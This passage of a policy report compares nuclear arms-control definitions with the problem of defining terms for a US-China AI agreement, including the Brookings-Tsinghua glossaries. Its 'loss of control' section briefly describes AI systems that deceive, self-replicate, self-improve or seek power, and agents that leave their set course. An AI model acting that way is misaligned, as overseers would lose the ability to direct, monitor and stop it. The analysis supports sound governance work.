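| Building an experimental prototype of a nuclear explosive | Manufacture |
| Producing components relevant only to a nuclear explosive | Manufacture |
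| Any activity whose purpose, on the facts, is to acquire a nuclear explosive | Tends to show a breach |
| Enriching uranium or stockpiling fissionable material for a peaceful program, under inspection | Not a breach in itself |
| Developing plutonium-fueled power reactors under inspection, including research on plutonium metal | Not a breach in itself |

Arms control specialists call these the Foster criteria. They combine a test of purpose with a test of whether a component has any other use, and in doubtful cases they favor work that is open to inspection. Foster added that inspection would help ease suspicion but could not by itself establish whether an activity complied with the treaty. His answer is an American interpretation, so it does not bind other parties.

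### Inspecting the material instead of the bomb

A country cannot make a nuclear explosive without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce and can be weighed. Article III of the NPT makes use of this by requiring countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programs. These safeguards are a system of records and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

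The inspectors' basic unit is the "significant quantity," which the IAEA (2022) defines in its safeguards glossary as roughly the amount of material at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For uranium, it is measured by the weight of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The figure is 25 kg for highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 percent uranium-235, and 75 kg for uranium below that level, which needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb.

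The agency uses these figures to plan its inspections, which aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity soon enough for other governments to react. For material that could go into a weapon with little further processing, the goal is about a month. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* corrects the common mistake of treating the figures as the minimum needed to build a bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The figures aren't legal limits either, since a country may own tons of plutonium if it accounts for all of it.

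Even a substance that can be weighed is hard to track exactly. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore supplement the bookkeeping with seals, cameras and surprise visits. But their main task is to check whether any material is missing, and they can do that without deciding what "manufacture" means.

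### What the missing definitions cost

The proxy fails when a country works on a bomb without using nuclear material. In December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had done coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some of it continued afterward. It also found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills. This looks like a breach of the NPT under Foster's test of purpose, but it is much less clear whether it is one judging by his examples of prototypes and components.

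Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers filled some of this gap by listing specific activities, including simulating nuclear explosives on computers and developing the detonator systems that compress a bomb's core. The list applied only to Iran, and only under that deal.

The treaty also has no rule against stopping one step short of a bomb. By June 2025, according to the IAEA, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. On June 12, the agency's board found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. The board could make this finding without deciding whether Iran was manufacturing a weapon. Israel, which has never joined the NPT, began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attack on June 22. The safeguards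 proxy led to a formal finding, but it did not settle how close to a bomb Iran could come before an adversary attacked.

Japan keeps more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, over a thousand significant quantities, yet faces far less suspicion. Its material is under inspection, and other governments mostly trust its intentions. Inspectors can use scales and cameras to establish where the plutonium is, but governments still have to judge what its owner plans to do with it.

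Other words in the treaty are also disputed. The United States stores nuclear weapons in allied NATO countries, and Russia has a similar arrangement with Belarus. Whether such arrangements violate Articles I and II is, according to Hood (2026), one of the most divisive questions in the nuclear field. Meeker argued in 1967 that no transfer takes place as long as the warheads stay under American control. The governments involved accept this argument, but few of their critics do.

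India's first nuclear test, on May 18, 1974, is a weaker example of the cost, because India had refused to sign the NPT and better drafting would not have helped. The Indian government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion," although Raja Ramanna, the scientist who had led the work, said in 1997 that it had been a bomb. The NPT's wording would have covered the device under either name. The argument over the label concerned India's promises of peaceful use to Canada, which had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, and to the United States, which had supplied heavy water for the reactor. The exporting countries responded by agreeing on common rules for nuclear sales, which they made public in 1978.

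### Zero yield and the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" without defining an explosion. According to an American analysis of the treaty, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, the United States decided at the start of the talks that a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems.

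Very small experiments make "explosion" hard to define. Laboratories can use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, which is called a subcritical experiment. They can also conduct hydronuclear experiments, in which a chain reaction begins and dies out almost at once, releasing perhaps as much energy as a few pounds of TNT. A definition would have had to include or exclude each kind, and any limit above zero would have let laboratories test up to that limit. Washington and Moscow had agreed on a numerical limit of 150 kilotons for underground tests in 1974, though they argued for years about how to measure yields.

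The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty settled on "zero yield," a phrase that does not appear in the treaty. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, dates the breakthrough to 1995, when the United States and France committed to zero yield. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, cites the negotiating record and President Bill Clinton's August 1995 proposal to support its reading that the treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. On the American reading, the treaty therefore prohibits hydronuclear experiments but allows subcritical ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* counts 28 subcritical experiments in Nevada between 1997 and August 2014.

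Russian officials told their parliament in 2000 that hydronuclear tests would violate the treaty, so Russia and the United States appear to share a definition. Even so, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said in May 2019 that Russia had probably carried out extremely low-yield tests at its Arctic site, but he offered no public evidence. Distant instruments cannot reliably detect a hydronuclear experiment deep underground, and the treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. It is not yet in force because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

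The dispute grew sharper in the fall of 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or flights of the missiles that carry warheads, and that statements from other senior officials did not clear this up. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the warheads, already tests them in many ways without a nuclear explosion. An "equal basis" also depends on what other countries are doing. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny.

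The argument has since focused on China. In July 2026, *Holding the line* (2026), an opinion piece in the state-owned China Daily, praised China's 30-year moratorium on testing as evidence of restraint and reliability. By September, American officials were pressing Beijing in confidential talks about suspected tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On September 30, the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the allegation that China tests secretly by "decoupling," or exploding a device inside a large cavity to muffle the shock.

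The allegation against China is mainly about whether explosions took place, which a definition of "nuclear explosion" would not settle. A country has little reason to muffle an experiment already too small to detect, so decoupling implies explosions that would break the treaty under any interpretation.

### What could play these parts for AI

The NPT's undefined terms rested on physics that scientists in both superpowers understood in the same way. A nuclear explosive needs a fast, self-sustaining chain reaction, and American and Soviet officials would have agreed on whether nearly any device was one. AI has no such test, because researchers disagree about which abilities would let one state overpower another, and even about whether there is a threshold to find.

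Automated AI research may offer the closest parallel. A chain reaction grows when each splitting atom causes more than one other atom to split, and one could similarly ask whether each improvement in an AI system leads to a larger one. Physicists can measure how neutrons multiply, but there is no agreed way to measure the equivalent in an AI laboratory's research.

For an AI treaty, the best substitute for plutonium is advanced AI chips. Few companies can make them, inspectors could count them, and large numbers of them need a lot of electricity. They also have civilian uses, as nuclear material does, but nuclear safeguards have dealt with that problem for decades.

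Chips are a worse proxy than nuclear material in other ways. The amount of plutonium needed for a simple bomb has changed little since 1945, so the IAEA can keep the same significant quantities for decades. The computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls as methods improve. If it halved every year, a project that needed 32,000 chips today would need 1,000 in five years, and a fixed "significant quantity" of chips would soon be too high to catch it. A thief can also copy a finished model, unlike plutonium, so a state could run a rival's best system and still pass every chip count. Nuclear work tends to leave particles that inspectors can find on a cloth swab years later, but the main traces of a finished computation are records that its owner can delete.

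Foster's criteria would apply only partly to AI. He could point to components with no use except in a nuclear explosive, but a dangerous AI project uses much the same chips, data and software as a commercial one. His more lenient treatment of inspected work is easier to adapt. Two governments could leave "destabilizing" undefined and require each other to declare every site with more than a certain number of chips. An undeclared site would then be a breach regardless of what its computers were doing, much as Iran's undeclared material was.

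The NPT is also an awkward political model for an AI agreement between the United States and China, which would be restricting their own laboratories. The NPT's drafters were mainly restricting other countries, and the treaty did not require either superpower to give up a weapon or admit an inspector. The test ban is a closer match because it restricts the countries that wrote it. Those countries largely agree on what "zero yield" means, but they have still accused each other of tests that outsiders cannot confirm.

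## Compiling glossaries in two languages

American and Chinese officials have no shared vocabulary for AI like the one that American and Russian scientists built over decades for nuclear explosions. Experts outside government have tried to supply one by compiling glossaries in English and Chinese. A joint glossary gives one definition of each term that both sides have agreed on, while a parallel glossary gives each side's own definition so that readers can compare them. Neither kind commits a government to anything, so experts can begin long before there is a treaty to negotiate.

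### The procedure

The best-documented example is the National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, which has about 1,000 terms. A group from the US National Academy of Sciences and a group from the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament wrote it together. The two groups had met for almost 20 years to discuss nuclear arms control. Even with interpreters and bilingual members, they had often found that they understood the same term differently.

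US and Chinese scientists decided in April 2006 to compile a nuclear glossary. The Chinese group drew up the first list of terms, and the two groups exchanged drafts by email and met in September 2006 and March 2007. Experts in both countries then reviewed the text, and the scientists settled the final entries in November 2007. The US National Academies unveiled the book on November 20, 2008, according to Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008).

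For most terms, the compilers only had to agree on a translation. Where a term had one meaning in one language but several possible equivalents in the other, they wrote a common definition and published it in both. Where a term meant different things within one language, for instance to soldiers and to diplomats, they listed each meaning. They took definitions from existing texts when they could, and preferred international documents because government ones are more likely to reflect one side's doctrine.

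A careful team also checks each translation by asking someone who has not seen the English to translate the Chinese back. The Chinese title of the 2008 glossary, for example, translates "nuclear security" as 核安全. The *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), by the five nuclear powers' P5 Working Group, instead uses 核安全 for "nuclear safety" (preventing accidents) and 核安保 for "nuclear security" (preventing theft and sabotage). A translator who put the 2008 title back into English today might well write "nuclear safety glossary." The Chinese name of China's AI Safety Governance Framework also uses 安全, so an American cannot tell from the name alone whether the document is about accidents, attacks or both.

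Russian has a similar ambiguity. The five powers' glossary translates "reentry vehicle," the part of a missile that carries a weapon back through the atmosphere, as боеголовка. Another entry uses the same noun, with the adjective "nuclear," for the warhead. A Russian reader has to work out from context whether a limit on боеголовки would apply to the vehicles or to the warheads inside them.

The terms in the 2008 glossary were expected to change. The plan was to review the list about a year after publication and to update an online version that showed every change. According to the National Academies, the follow-up work added only a small number of terms.

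The choice between a joint and a parallel glossary depends mostly on how much the two sides disagree. Negotiators can copy a joint definition into a treaty. But if the experts cannot agree on a term, they may drop it or use constructive ambiguity, which hides the disagreement from outsiders. A parallel glossary keeps the difficult terms and makes the disagreement public, but it leaves negotiators without agreed wording.

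### Joint glossaries in official use

The 2008 glossary had an official successor. In 2011, the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, or P5, set up a working group on nuclear terms. They hoped it would make their consultations more efficient, according to a conference statement reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). China led the group. Experts met in Beijing in September 2013 and set the milestones for a first edition, according to a later P5 statement on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China submitted that edition to the United Nations on behalf of all five governments in *Note verbale dated 4 May 2015 from the Permanent Mission of China* (2015). The National Academies say the 2008 glossary led to this one, although they are describing the influence of their own work.

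The five governments began a second phase in January 2019. Their experts met three times in Beijing that year and once in London in February 2020, and added 60 terms in English, Chinese, French and Russian. The P5 (2021) submitted the new edition to the NPT's review conference on December 31, 2021, ten years after the working group began.

Five governments, two of them hostile to the other three on many issues, had agreed on definitions in four languages, but they had made sure that the definitions would not bind them. The foreword to the 2022 edition states that the glossary has no legal status and commits no country to any position in present or future negotiations. The 2015 edition defines "nuclear weapon," which the NPT's drafters had left undefined, but because of this disclaimer the definition does not fill the gap in the treaty.

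The choice of terms also made agreement easier. Only three of the 60 new entries are about strategic policy. Most of the others cover technical subjects such as inspection, reactors and fuel, in which engineers already share a vocabulary. Des Browne, a former British defense secretary, counted the common definitions among the five powers' results in an article for the European Leadership Network (2020), but he was disappointed by their progress on disarmament and had called the group "a cartel." The five have not concluded a new nuclear arms control treaty with one another since 2015, so nobody has tried the definitions in a binding text.

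American and Russian experts from the EastWest Institute, an American research organization that has since closed, and Moscow State University published a joint glossary of 20 cybersecurity terms in 2011 and expanded it to 40 in 2014. They had to work around the Russian government's preference for the term "information security," which can include what people read online, while Americans usually use "cybersecurity" to mean the protection of computers and networks. In June 2013, Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a direct line for cybersecurity incidents. Their joint statement referred to "information and communications technologies," which let them avoid choosing between the two terms.

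Allies agree on terms faster. In December 2022, the European Union and the United States promised a common AI terminology. They published 65 terms in May 2023 and a second edition in April 2024. Officials ran the project, worked in English and had no military secrets at stake. Even so, neither side used the list for its most important AI rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 took its definition of artificial intelligence from an existing American statute, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 closely followed the wording of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The legislators and lawyers who write binding texts have their own reasons for preferring a definition, and a glossary is only one of the sources they can use.

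### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The main American and Chinese work on AI terms comes from a Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts and former officials. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing began the dialogue in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, has led the American team. The Chinese glossary group includes professors from the military's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels, so its members know how the Chinese military uses the terms, though they do not speak for it.

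The teams chose to write parallel glossaries. In Munich on February 18, 2024, they discussed their first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction." They compared the definitions that government agencies in each country had already published. The Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they did not look for a shared definition, which it calls the lowest common denominator.

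Each side released its first full set of definitions on August 30, 2024. The American entries are in a glossary that the Brookings Institution (2024) has since extended twice, and the 26 Chinese entries are in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). At their next meeting in Munich, on February 13 and 14, 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, as Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports. They published these definitions in March 2025. On January 20, 2026, both released an entry for one more term, "loss of control." A publication list on Tsinghua CISS's website that runs to September 2026 includes no later part of *Glossary Research*.

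Some participants had hoped for a joint glossary. In the Brookings Institution's *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion, Xiao Qian of CISS cited the nuclear powers' success as a reason to attempt one on AI. News coverage has sometimes implied that a joint AI glossary already exists. In *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, Xu (2025) reported that Kahl described a "shared glossary" that gave experts from both countries a common framework. An official who knew the work only from such accounts could easily assume that the two sides had agreed on the definitions.

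Because the teams started from government texts, their entries reflect each side's doctrine. The American definition of autonomous weapons comes from a Pentagon directive, while the Chinese entry quotes Beijing's 2022 working paper, which classifies such weapons as acceptable or unacceptable. The glossaries are therefore a good guide to what officials are likely to mean, but the experts rarely tried wording that went beyond what the governments had already approved.

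Similarly worded definitions can also differ in what they cover. Both sides define an unmanned system as an electromechanical system that carries out missions with no human operator on board, but only the American entry excludes missiles, rockets and artillery. If the two governments agreed to limit unmanned systems, they could discover only afterward that one of them had counted cruise missiles.

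### "Meaningful human control"

Both governments say humans should control AI weapons, so the entries for "meaningful human control" are a good test of how much they agree.

| | American entry | Chinese entry |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the term | Quotes a primer by two American scholars, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre | Describes it as a concept from scholars' papers, "not an official military term" |
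| What the human does | Makes informed, conscious decisions about using weapons | Confirms at key points, such as verifying the target, locking on to it and just before the strike |
| What the human knows | Enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful | No requirement |
| Design and training | Developers design and test the weapon for effective control, and operators have proper training | No requirement |
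| What the machine may do | No separate limit | Its predictions or judgment may not be the only basis for action |

The American entry mainly concerns the quality of a decision, and the Chinese entry its timing. Suppose an officer approves every strike by pressing a button but sees only a number on a screen. That would satisfy the Chinese entry but not the American one, because the officer doesn't know enough to judge whether the strike is lawful. Now suppose a well-trained officer studies an area, concludes that it contains only enemy tanks, and releases a drone that finds and attacks them without further approval. That could satisfy the American entry but not the Chinese one, because nobody confirms each target before the strike.

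The Chinese text of the 2024 glossary translates "meaningful" as 有目的的 ("purposeful") instead of the more usual 有意义的. An officer can press a button purposefully without making a meaningful decision. The Chinese text also requires a person to give the *final* confirmation (最后确认) at each key point, but the English version omits "final." A reader of the English could conclude that a machine may still change the target after a person has approved it.

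Neither entry records official policy. The Pentagon's phrase, which the American glossary lists separately, is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military uses of AI. If they did, their officials will have at least three different tests to choose from when they put the agreement in writing.

### "Loss of control"

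"Loss of control" is one of the two outcomes that MAIM is meant to prevent. Li Qiang, a professor of military law, wrote the Chinese entry for the term in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He notes that Chinese writing on AI had no established definition, so he had to construct one.

| | American entry | Chinese entry |
|---|---|---|
| The system misbehaves | Not enough by itself | Enough by itself, if the system does not operate according to the goals that humans intended |
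| Humans lose their hold | They are unable "to direct or oversee" the system | They cannot effectively oversee the system's operation and intervene in it |
| Causes | Include misalignment (goals that differ from those its makers intended) and a capacity for deception, self-improvement or self-replication | None in the definition itself; a government text that Li quotes describes a sudden leap in intelligence, self-awareness, self-replication and a search for power |
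| Related cases | None | AI agents that leave their set course, with unpredictable physical results; extremists who learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles |

The most important word in the Chinese definition is 或者 ("or"), because it means that either of the two conditions is enough. Suppose a trading program begins to sell shares its owners wanted to keep, and the staff notice and shut it down a minute later. This is a loss of control under the Chinese definition, because the program did not follow its intended goals. It is not one under the American definition, because the staff could see what was happening and stop it.

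Connecting words such as "or" also matter. In ordinary English, people who are "unable to direct or oversee" a system can do neither. If engineers could watch a system's every step but could not stop it, a strict reader could say that they had not lost control under the American definition. They would have lost control under the Chinese definition, which requires both oversight and the ability to intervene. The American team probably did not intend that result, and changing one word would prevent it.

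The two entries differ most over weapons knowledge. An AI system that teaches a terrorist to make nerve gas may be doing what its user asks, and its owner may be able to switch it off at any time. Li includes this case because China's AI Safety Governance Framework treats a failure to contain such knowledge as a loss of control. American specialists would normally call it misuse. If Beijing used the new incident channel to report this kind of loss of control, officials in Washington might start looking for a system that had escaped from its operators.

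The English translation of this passage contains a serious error. The Chinese text warns of what could happen if people cannot manage the knowledge effectively (如不能有效管控), but the English reads "without insufficient management," which reverses the meaning. Most readers will guess what Li meant, but the same error in a treaty could give a lawyer grounds to dispute the text. A translator who translated the English back into Chinese would have found the mistake at once.

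Li also suggests adapting two tests from international law to AI systems. Judges have used them to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it organizes, coordinates or plans the group's military actions and also pays or equips it. It has "effective control" only if it gave direct orders for the particular acts. With an AI agent in place of the armed group, a laboratory that plans the agent's work but lets it choose its own steps would have overall control but not effective control.

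The American entry lacks this gradation, which negotiators could find useful. But judges developed the tests to assign responsibility for what a group had done. The tests do not measure whether anyone could have stopped the group, and a rival government would want to know that about an AI system.

The pairing of "loss of control" with 失控 has not become standard even in Beijing. On March 11, 2026, seven weeks after the two entries appeared, China's Defense Ministry issued a bilingual statement on military AI and translated 失控 in its title as "technological runaway." The ministry's translators had no obligation to follow a university glossary and may not have known about it.

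### Catastrophe in percentages

The American glossary defines catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a country's population, or would immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even temporarily. Its definition of existential risk applies the same percentages to the whole world. This is unusual, since most writers on the subject reserve "existential" for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could never recover.

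A threshold set as a percentage of the population represents very different numbers of people in the two countries. The United States has about 340 million people, so an event reaches the threshold when it permanently harms 68 million. China has about 1.4 billion, so the figure there is 280 million. Leaving infrastructure aside, an event that permanently harmed 100 million people would count as catastrophic in the United States but not in China. Chinese negotiators seem very unlikely to accept that. The entry also doesn't specify whether permanent harm means death, injury or something less, such as the loss of a livelihood.

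The 20 and 50 percent figures are the American team's own. CISS confirms that the Chinese side defined the same nine terms, but its published summary gives no Chinese figure, and there is no numerical threshold in its 2024 entries or its entry for "loss of control". Even if Beijing's experts accepted the American figures, these would be of little use for deterrence because they measure the damage after a disaster, which is too late for a government deciding whether to sabotage a project.

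The American entry for strategic stability is more relevant, and it is close to the usual arms control definition. It implies that an AI project is destabilizing if it gives either country a good reason to attack. That is circular, because a country could show that its rival's project was destabilizing by having a good reason to bomb it. The entry also refers only to military force, so it leaves out covert tampering and perhaps cyberattacks, the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder.

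### The missing entries

Neither side has published an entry for training compute, frontier model or automated AI research. The teams did not publish the other 11 risk terms they proposed in Munich, so they may have discussed some of these three privately. But a negotiator who wanted to limit the projects MAIM addresses would find no definition of them in either glossary.

This is partly because the dialogue is about AI in national security and began with weapons. It is also because the teams looked first for definitions that their governments had already published. Armed forces have long had official dictionaries for ammunition and chains of command, but they have had little reason to define a training run.

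The term "frontier model" also poses a political problem. Dong Ting, a member of the Chinese glossary group, described it in an essay for Tsinghua CISS as American terminology that draws attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems. In her view, this presents American companies both as sources of danger and as essential partners in controlling it. She considers assessing AI risk a strategic contest because nobody can yet prove which risk is greatest. A Chinese expert who shares this view might hesitate to define the term, since defining it would help establish it.

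The Chinese glossary comes closest to covering training compute in its seventh entry, which corresponds to an American entry on swarms of robots that coordinate to carry out a task. The Chinese word 集群 can mean either a swarm or a computer cluster, so the Chinese team included a 2022 national standard's definition of an "artificial intelligence cluster" as a set of AI computing units under unified control. The units can be servers or specialized AI processors. This is the only definition in either glossary of the hardware behind a large AI project, but American readers would have to look for it under swarms. The definition doesn't specify a minimum size, or whether two linked data centers make one cluster.

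Computing power (算力) appears only in passing, in a quotation about the development of AI. The Chinese team included the quotation in its entry for "artificial intelligence" but left it out of the English version.

Automated AI research has an even weaker counterpart. The American entry for "loss of control" lists self-improvement as a possible cause but does not define it. A laboratory that handed most of its research to AI systems while its staff still directed and oversaw the work would not have lost control in the American sense, though a rival could still have good reason to fear it.

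### What the glossaries have achieved

The teams' conversations may have helped to prepare the Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, but there is little sign that the glossary did. The two teams had reported a common understanding on that point by the spring of 2024, months before they published any definitions, and the glossary has no entry on nuclear command. Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining billionaire whose foundation helps to fund the dialogue, made the largest claim for the glossary, saying at the public discussion in January 2025 that its publication had led to the presidents' agreement. Kahl said only that the presidents had endorsed a principle on which the teams already agreed.

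Dong Ting's claim is more modest and easier to believe. She said the work let the two sides see where their perceptions of risk differ and understand why. The entries for "loss of control" do this well. In an afternoon, a careful reader can find several disagreements in them that might otherwise have come to light during an emergency. She also recalled that when she joined the project in 2023, everyone agreed on the need to manage AI risks but kept running into the question of what exactly those risks were.

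The value of the exercise depends on someone comparing the two glossaries. They are on separate websites, and neither sets the American and Chinese entries side by side or comments on the differences. The 2008 nuclear glossary marks the terms that have more than one meaning, so its readers don't have to find the differences themselves.

The dialogue also has a method for finding disagreements that readers would miss. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote imaginary crises for the two teams and deliberately made it impossible to tell which country had caused the accident. Officials could test definitions the same way. Each side would receive the same 20 imaginary events, decide separately which were losses of control, and then exchange answers. The new incident channel would be a good place to try this, because its staff may have only a few hours to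 decide whether a real event belongs in it.

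## Turning a definition into a counting rule: the SALT and START treaties

Governments that want to limit a weapon have to agree on its definition and on how many each side has. The United States and the Soviet Union began working on the count in 1969, in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Their satellites could photograph the launchers for long-range missiles, mostly underground silos and tubes on submarines, but couldn't show how many nuclear warheads were inside a missile.

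Warheads mattered increasingly because both countries were developing multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. A state that struck first with such missiles could destroy many enemy missiles in their silos while using few of its own. The negotiators therefore wrote counting rules that relied on something visible instead of the hidden number of warheads.

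### The undefined "heavy" missile of 1972

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first SALT agreements on May 26, 1972. One of them, the five-year Interim Agreement, stopped both countries from building more fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The text, in NTI's *SALT I*, defines ICBMs by a distance anyone can measure on a map, from the northeastern border of the continental United States to the northwestern border of the continental Soviet Union.

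Article II also banned converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones. According to a summary published by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), this kept the Soviet Union from replacing older missiles with ones like the SS-9, then its largest. But the agreement didn't define "light" or "heavy."

After failing to get a common definition, the American delegation announced its own on the last day of the talks. The United States would regard an ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service on either side. The Soviet delegation said that it disagreed and that the agreement did not need a definition. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was larger than its earlier light missiles. American officials raised the matter in early 1975, but the State Department acknowledged, in a report printed in the Senate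 Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), that the new missile did not violate the agreement.

The two delegations handled silo size better than the definition of "heavy", on which they never agreed. They had agreed that neither side would "significantly" increase the dimensions of its silos, and the American negotiator, Gerard Smith, stated that this meant by no more than 10 to 15 percent. His Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, replied that this matched the Soviet understanding, which made the American interpretation a shared one.

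The agreed figure still left a gap because a silo has both width and depth. Making a silo 15 percent wider increases its volume by 32 percent (1.15² ≈ 1.32), but making it 15 percent deeper as well brings the increase to 52 percent (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). SALT II closed the gap in 1979 by limiting the increase in volume to 32 percent, regardless of which dimensions changed.

The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that the Soviet Union left crucial terms undefined to protect missiles it was developing. The timing is consistent with this claim, since Soviet engineers were flight-testing the SS-19 by the fall of 1973 and must have designed it well before then. The timing does not prove the motive, but a government has an obvious reason to resist a definition that would cover something it is already building.

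SALT II finally defined a heavy ICBM, using the SS-19 as the threshold. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* reproduces the text that President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna on June 18, 1979. An ICBM is heavy if its launch weight or throw-weight exceeds that of the heaviest light ICBM either side had deployed by that date. Throw-weight is roughly a missile's payload: its reentry vehicles, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any decoys. An attached statement identifies the SS-19 as the heaviest light missile by both measures. The United States gained a much clearer test, but it had to accept the missile it had complained about as "light."

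### Choosing what to count

American officials disagreed among themselves about which number best represented the danger. According to *SALT II*, an official history by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, national security adviser Henry Kissinger listed four possible meanings of equality between the two arsenals: an equal ability to strike first, an equal ability to strike back, equal numbers of launchers and reentry vehicles, or an equal capacity for "assured destruction."

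James Schlesinger, who became defense secretary in 1973, thought throw-weight mainly determined a missile force's strength, because a missile that can lift more can carry more warheads or larger ones. A couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with large payloads might destroy the American Minuteman ICBMs in their silos. Kissinger's staff preferred to count launchers and missiles with MIRVs, partly because they thought Moscow would be more likely to agree. Pentagon officials found these measures "superficially attractive." The Air Force, which operated the Minuteman missiles, considered the threat to them grossly exaggerated.

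In November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev met in Vladivostok and adopted the simpler measures. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* calls the meeting a major breakthrough. SALT II used throw-weight to classify individual missiles but did not limit total throw-weight, which was probably a closer proxy for the danger than the more visible one the two sides chose.

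### The ceilings

SALT II had four main ceilings, each applying to a subset of what the one above it covered. The totals in this table are sums of the figures the two governments exchanged when they signed the treaty.

| Ceiling | What counted | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | ICBM launchers, submarine missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 |
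| 1,320 | Launchers of missiles with MIRVs, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,049 | 752 |
| 1,200 | Launchers of missiles with MIRVs, on land or at sea | 1,046 | 752 |
| 820 | Launchers of ICBMs with MIRVs | 550 | 608 |

To reach 2,250, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 launchers or bombers and the United States 33. The treaty also covered ballistic missiles launched from aircraft, but neither country had any.

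The numbers were political bargains. At a meeting in September 1977, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Carter asked for a limit of 1,200 and Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko offered 1,250. Carter said the gap of 120 between 1,200 and 1,320 would leave room for bombers with cruise missiles, which he saw as compensation for the Soviet lead in heavy missiles. The Soviet Union could have 308 modern heavy missiles, while the only American ones were old. The limit of 820 was also a compromise. In the office's *Memorandum of Conversation* from an earlier session, the Americans wanted 800, and Gromyko offered 820 if each bomber with cruise missiles counted as one missile with MIRVs.

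### Presuming the worst of a missile type

The ceilings of 1,320, 1,200 and 820 required a way to tell which missiles had MIRVs. SALT II did this in three steps.

1. If either side had tested a type of missile in flight with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as having them. It made no difference if others of the type had flown with a single warhead.
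2. Any launcher that contained or launched such a missile counted as a launcher of missiles with MIRVs.
3. All other launchers of the same type then counted too, except those used only for testing or training.

The rule worked because long-range missile tests take place in the open, where the other side can track them. Each side could therefore use one observed test to classify hundreds of missiles in closed silos. An SS-19 carrying one warhead still counted as a missile with MIRVs, since other SS-19s had been tested with up to six.

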